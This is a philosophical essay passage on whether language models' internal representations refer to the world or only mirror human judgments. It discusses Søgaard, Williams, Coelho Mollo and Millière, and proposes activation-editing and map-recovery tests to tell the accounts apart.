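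In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) distinguishes strong reference, where a word refers to the world itself, from weak reference, where it refers to something in a representation of the world. He argues that language models have at least weak reference, because their similarities match those in independently produced representations, such as image networks, databases of facts and brain recordings. On this view, a match with human colour similarity is already a kind of reference, with no need for a further inference from people's judgments to the physical world.

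Søgaard's main argument concerns translation. Researchers have built bilingual dictionaries by aligning the word vectors of two languages without any translated examples. He argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only grammar and the relations between words. But two languages could have similar relations between their words because their speakers live in similar surroundings and talk about similar things. Aligning those relations would then produce a dictionary even if no vector referred to anything.

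Weak reference also does not determine when a network is wrong. People's similarity judgments and the evolutionary tree are both representations of animals, but they disagree about the whale, so a network that matches one will conflict with the other. Søgaard could reply that people never have direct access to the world and always compare representations. But biologists revised their classification of whales when new evidence contradicted it, so the accuracy of some representations depends on more than their agreement with other representations.

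### Whether a model uses the similarities

Williams holds that a correspondence gives a state content only if the system exploits it. For this, the system's processing must respond to the internal relations, and its success must depend on how well those relations match what they supposedly represent.

He illustrates the need for a response with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their colours might happen to match some relation in a person's surroundings. But no process in the brain responds to the colour of neurons, so the match would not affect what the person thinks.

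A similarity matrix could have the same defect, because researchers calculate the cosine between two activation vectors that the next layer of the network may never compare. Williams discusses a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick that gives an example of better evidence. When a language model answered that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, some of its layers added a particular vector to the activations. The researchers added that vector while the model was processing other countries, and it pushed the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". The change had no effect in 37 percent of cases. The result suggests that such a model uses the difference between a country's vector and its capital's, but it does not show that models use overall closeness, which is what RSA measures.

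A match is harder to interpret when the model was trained on text. Colours that look alike may have names that occur in similar sentences. A model that predicts the next word could therefore rely on how people use "turquoise" and "navy", and its similarities would match those between the colours only as a side effect. FastText's match with CIELAB fits this explanation, as does Nava and Wyart's derivation of hierarchy from word counts.

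Williams separates the two explanations by imagining that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard yet. "Warsaw" is then a wrong answer if the model's task is to state facts, but still a right one if its task is to predict what people write. What a state can be right or wrong about therefore depends on the model's task.

Williams proposes that a system's training determines its task. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but the habit survived because those things were usually food, so the frog's task is to catch food. Training a model on text strengthens whatever helps it predict the next word. Later training on human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers, can strengthen answers because they are accurate. Williams adds that a model trained only to predict text might still use an accurate representation of the world as an intermediate step. For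 example, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the correct capital and then change it.

### Facts or the raters' beliefs

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also argue that structure is not sufficient, because mappings between two sets of things are trivially easy to find. That objection applies less directly to RSA, where the researcher fixes in advance which vector goes with which item. A related problem remains, though, because one network can match several structures at once, as the network in the animal example matches people's judgments, habitat and, more weakly, descent.

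On this account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing and learning or selection favoured the state for that reason. The information can be acquired indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still have thoughts about it because they learned of it from others. A language model learns about uranium from text in a similar way.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on human feedback can meet the selection condition. Raters rank a model's answers by rules that usually include truthfulness, so training favours states that help produce true answers. These states then have the function of getting facts right, and the model misrepresents something when they fail. In a 2026 post on the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that text prediction alone may meet the condition in restricted domains such as board games.

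*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) disputes this account of selection. It argues that activation vectors in a model trained only on text represent how words occur together, and that further training redirects them towards human beliefs expressed in text and ratings. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly argues that models get their connection to the world from human raters. He adds that theories based on selection became credible because they were applied to animals that had to find food and escape danger, and that they are less credible for systems selected for acceptable language.

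The frog shows why this objection is serious. A frog that swallows a pellet gets no nourishment, however much the pellet looked like a fly. But a model that gives a false answer the rater believes gets the same reward as for a true one. If most raters thought that whales were fish, training would favour "fish". The rater's approval shapes the model directly, and the facts affect it only as far as raters know them.

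Defenders of the original argument can reply that raters' beliefs are mostly true and that raters can look things up. Developers also train models on tasks that a program checks, for instance by running the model's code against a set of tests. The reward then depends on whether the code works, regardless of what anyone believes. This is a good answer for code and mathematics, but few similarity studies are about either.

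Studdiford and colleagues found a link between instruction tuning and human-like answers. This fits the view that later training brings models closer to people, but the tuning may simply teach a model how to do the task.

Søgaard raises a different problem for the selection view. Suppose developers apply human feedback to a model that already gives the best possible answers, so its weights do not change. The models before and after feedback are identical, but only the later one has the history that supposedly gives it reference. He considers this absurd, especially since developers constantly copy models. Philosophers who tie content to history usually accept such results. A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery may also be physically identical, but only the genuine one is money because of its origin.

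Even if feedback gives a model the function of stating facts, that function does not by itself extend to the similarities between its vectors. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that a selection theory needs functions directed at particular things in the world. Raters reward whole answers, not the placement of the whale's vector near the cow's, and the model could answer questions about whales correctly with the two vectors far apart.

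### The modest reading

A more cautious conclusion is that a match with human similarity judgments is evidence only that a network's representations resemble human ones. The arithmetic does not undermine this conclusion, which requires neither a correlation with the world nor a theory of content. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant defends a similar view of language models as a whole. He argues that they do not directly represent the world, but rather a class of appropriate language that their makers have constructed.

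The modest reading explains most of the results well, including why tuning a network to human judgments makes it easier for people to interpret and why networks trained on captions agree with people about photographs. It also predicts that networks will share human mistakes. For example, a map fitted to a language model's activations placed the dolphin under fish.

A match with human similarity judgments may not show that a network shares people's mental representations. The judgments are behaviour, and the free associations that Schiekiera and colleagues collected from language models were a poor guide to the models' activations. If people's judgments reveal their mental representations just as poorly, a match with the judgments shows little more than a likeness in behaviour.

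The modest reading does not imply that a network's states are about people. Someone who copies a map of Paris, mistakes included, produces another map of Paris, not a map of the first map. Likewise, a network that learns human similarity judgments from text might have states about whales that contain human errors. The match alone does not show whether the states are about whales or about people's ideas of whales.

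A poor match doesn't show that content is missing, either. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may have partly "alien" contents, because their training and standards of success differ from anything in human life. A model might track real features of the world that matter for prediction but that people never use to group things. If human similarity were the standard, those features would count as errors.

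### Which human influences make the argument circular

A test is circular if human judgment guarantees its result, whatever the network or the world is like. None of the four ways in which human judgment enters a comparison is circular for every purpose.

Using human ratings to test whether a network resembles people is not circular, because the network could have failed to match them. A claim about how the network relates to the world also needs evidence that human ratings correlate with the world. The argument becomes circular when a researcher takes that evidence from another human standard, for instance by checking the ratings against CIELAB and calling the agreement physical.

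Testing a reweighted network on the items used to fit its weights is circular, since enough weights can reproduce almost any ratings. On new items the test is not circular, because the network could still fail to match people, but it provides little evidence about the network's original similarities. The same is true after tuning a whole network to human choices. If researchers fit a network to people and then score it on something else, such as depth measured by a sensor, the test is not circular at all.

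A text-trained model and the people who rate words share habits of description, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, though it is not circular. In the same way, two newspapers that print the same agency report do not confirm each other, although the report may be accurate. The agreement between model and raters is only as reliable as the habits they share.

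Researchers can usually limit how much the choice of items, layers and labels weakens a result, for example by using one group's judgments to choose a layer and another group's to score it. But the comparison becomes circular when the same human categories supply both the training labels and the target, as when a classifier trained on WordNet's classes is credited with separating them.

### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

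Researchers can test whether a network's representations reflect human judgments or the structure of the world by scoring them against both on the same items. The test works best on items where the human and world structures are uncorrelated. If *b*, the correlation between those two structures, is 0, the formula reduces to *a*² + *c*² ≤ 1, so a network that correlates 0.8 with people cannot correlate above 0.6 with the world. On ordinary items, where people are mostly right, a network could score highly against both targets, and the scores would not show which one it reflects. A third target built from word counts would help show whether text statistics explain the network's representations better than either of the other two.

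Places are suitable test items because their locations do not depend on anyone's judgment. Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe reported in 1978 that people tend to place Reno, Nevada, north-east of San Diego, California, because Nevada lies mostly east of California. Reno is north-west of San Diego. Researchers have fitted simple models that recover the locations of places from the activations of the language model Llama-2. They could apply this method to cities that people misplace and check whether the errors in the recovered locations are in the same direction.

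If the recovered locations repeated people's errors, the network would probably have learned how people think or write about places. If they matched the map, the network would have information that human similarity judgments lack. It might have learned this from atlases and encyclopedias, so the result would not show that it had learned the facts independently of people. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, that would not matter, since people also learn most geography from others.

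Training networks without human data would remove the shared source. Evo 2's match with the bacterial tree comes closest to this, because people's everyday judgments had no part in the DNA it learned from. For objects, researchers could train one network on captioned photographs and an otherwise identical one on video from cameras that record continuously, without anyone choosing the scenes. The two collections would have to be similar in amount and variety. If both networks matched human similarity judgments equally well, people and networks would probably be picking up the same regularities in the world, as Shepard and Huh and colleagues would expect. If only the network trained on captioned photographs matched them, the captions would be the likelier source of the match.

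Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network trained to predict the recordings. The network would have far more information about the world than a language model does, but what it learned would still depend on what people looked at and how their senses worked.

Williams proposes testing whether a network uses the structure at all. Researchers would edit a layer's activations to bring their arrangement closer to the structure of the world, separately edit them to bring it closer to the structure of the text, and compare the effects on performance. The test works only if the two structures differ, as they do where "Australia" occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

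The invented whale vector (2, 4, 3) shows what such an edit involves.

| Edit to the whale's vector | Cosine with cow | Cosine with shark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| A quarter of the way towards the cow | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| A quarter of the way towards the shark | 0.57 | 0.88 |

Researchers would make each edit while the network answered questions about whales, such as how they breathe or feed their young. If moving the whale towards the cow improved the answers and moving it towards the shark made them worse, the network would be using closeness to represent something about the animals' biology. If neither edit had more effect than a random change of the same size, the similarity matrix would describe a pattern that the network does not use for those questions.

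Chen and colleagues (2023) carried out part of such a test on two language models, as Williams describes. They shifted the activations for city names towards or away from the correct location, as estimated by a fitted model, and asked which country each city was in. Shifts away from the correct location made the answers much worse, and shifts towards it made them slightly better. Chen and colleagues did not test a rival structure based on text, so the models might have been relying on that instead. They also scored the answers by geographical fact, although both models were trained only to predict text. For such models, Williams would count an edit as an improvement if it made the model predict words that are more probable in ordinary writing, even where ordinary writing gets the geography wrong.
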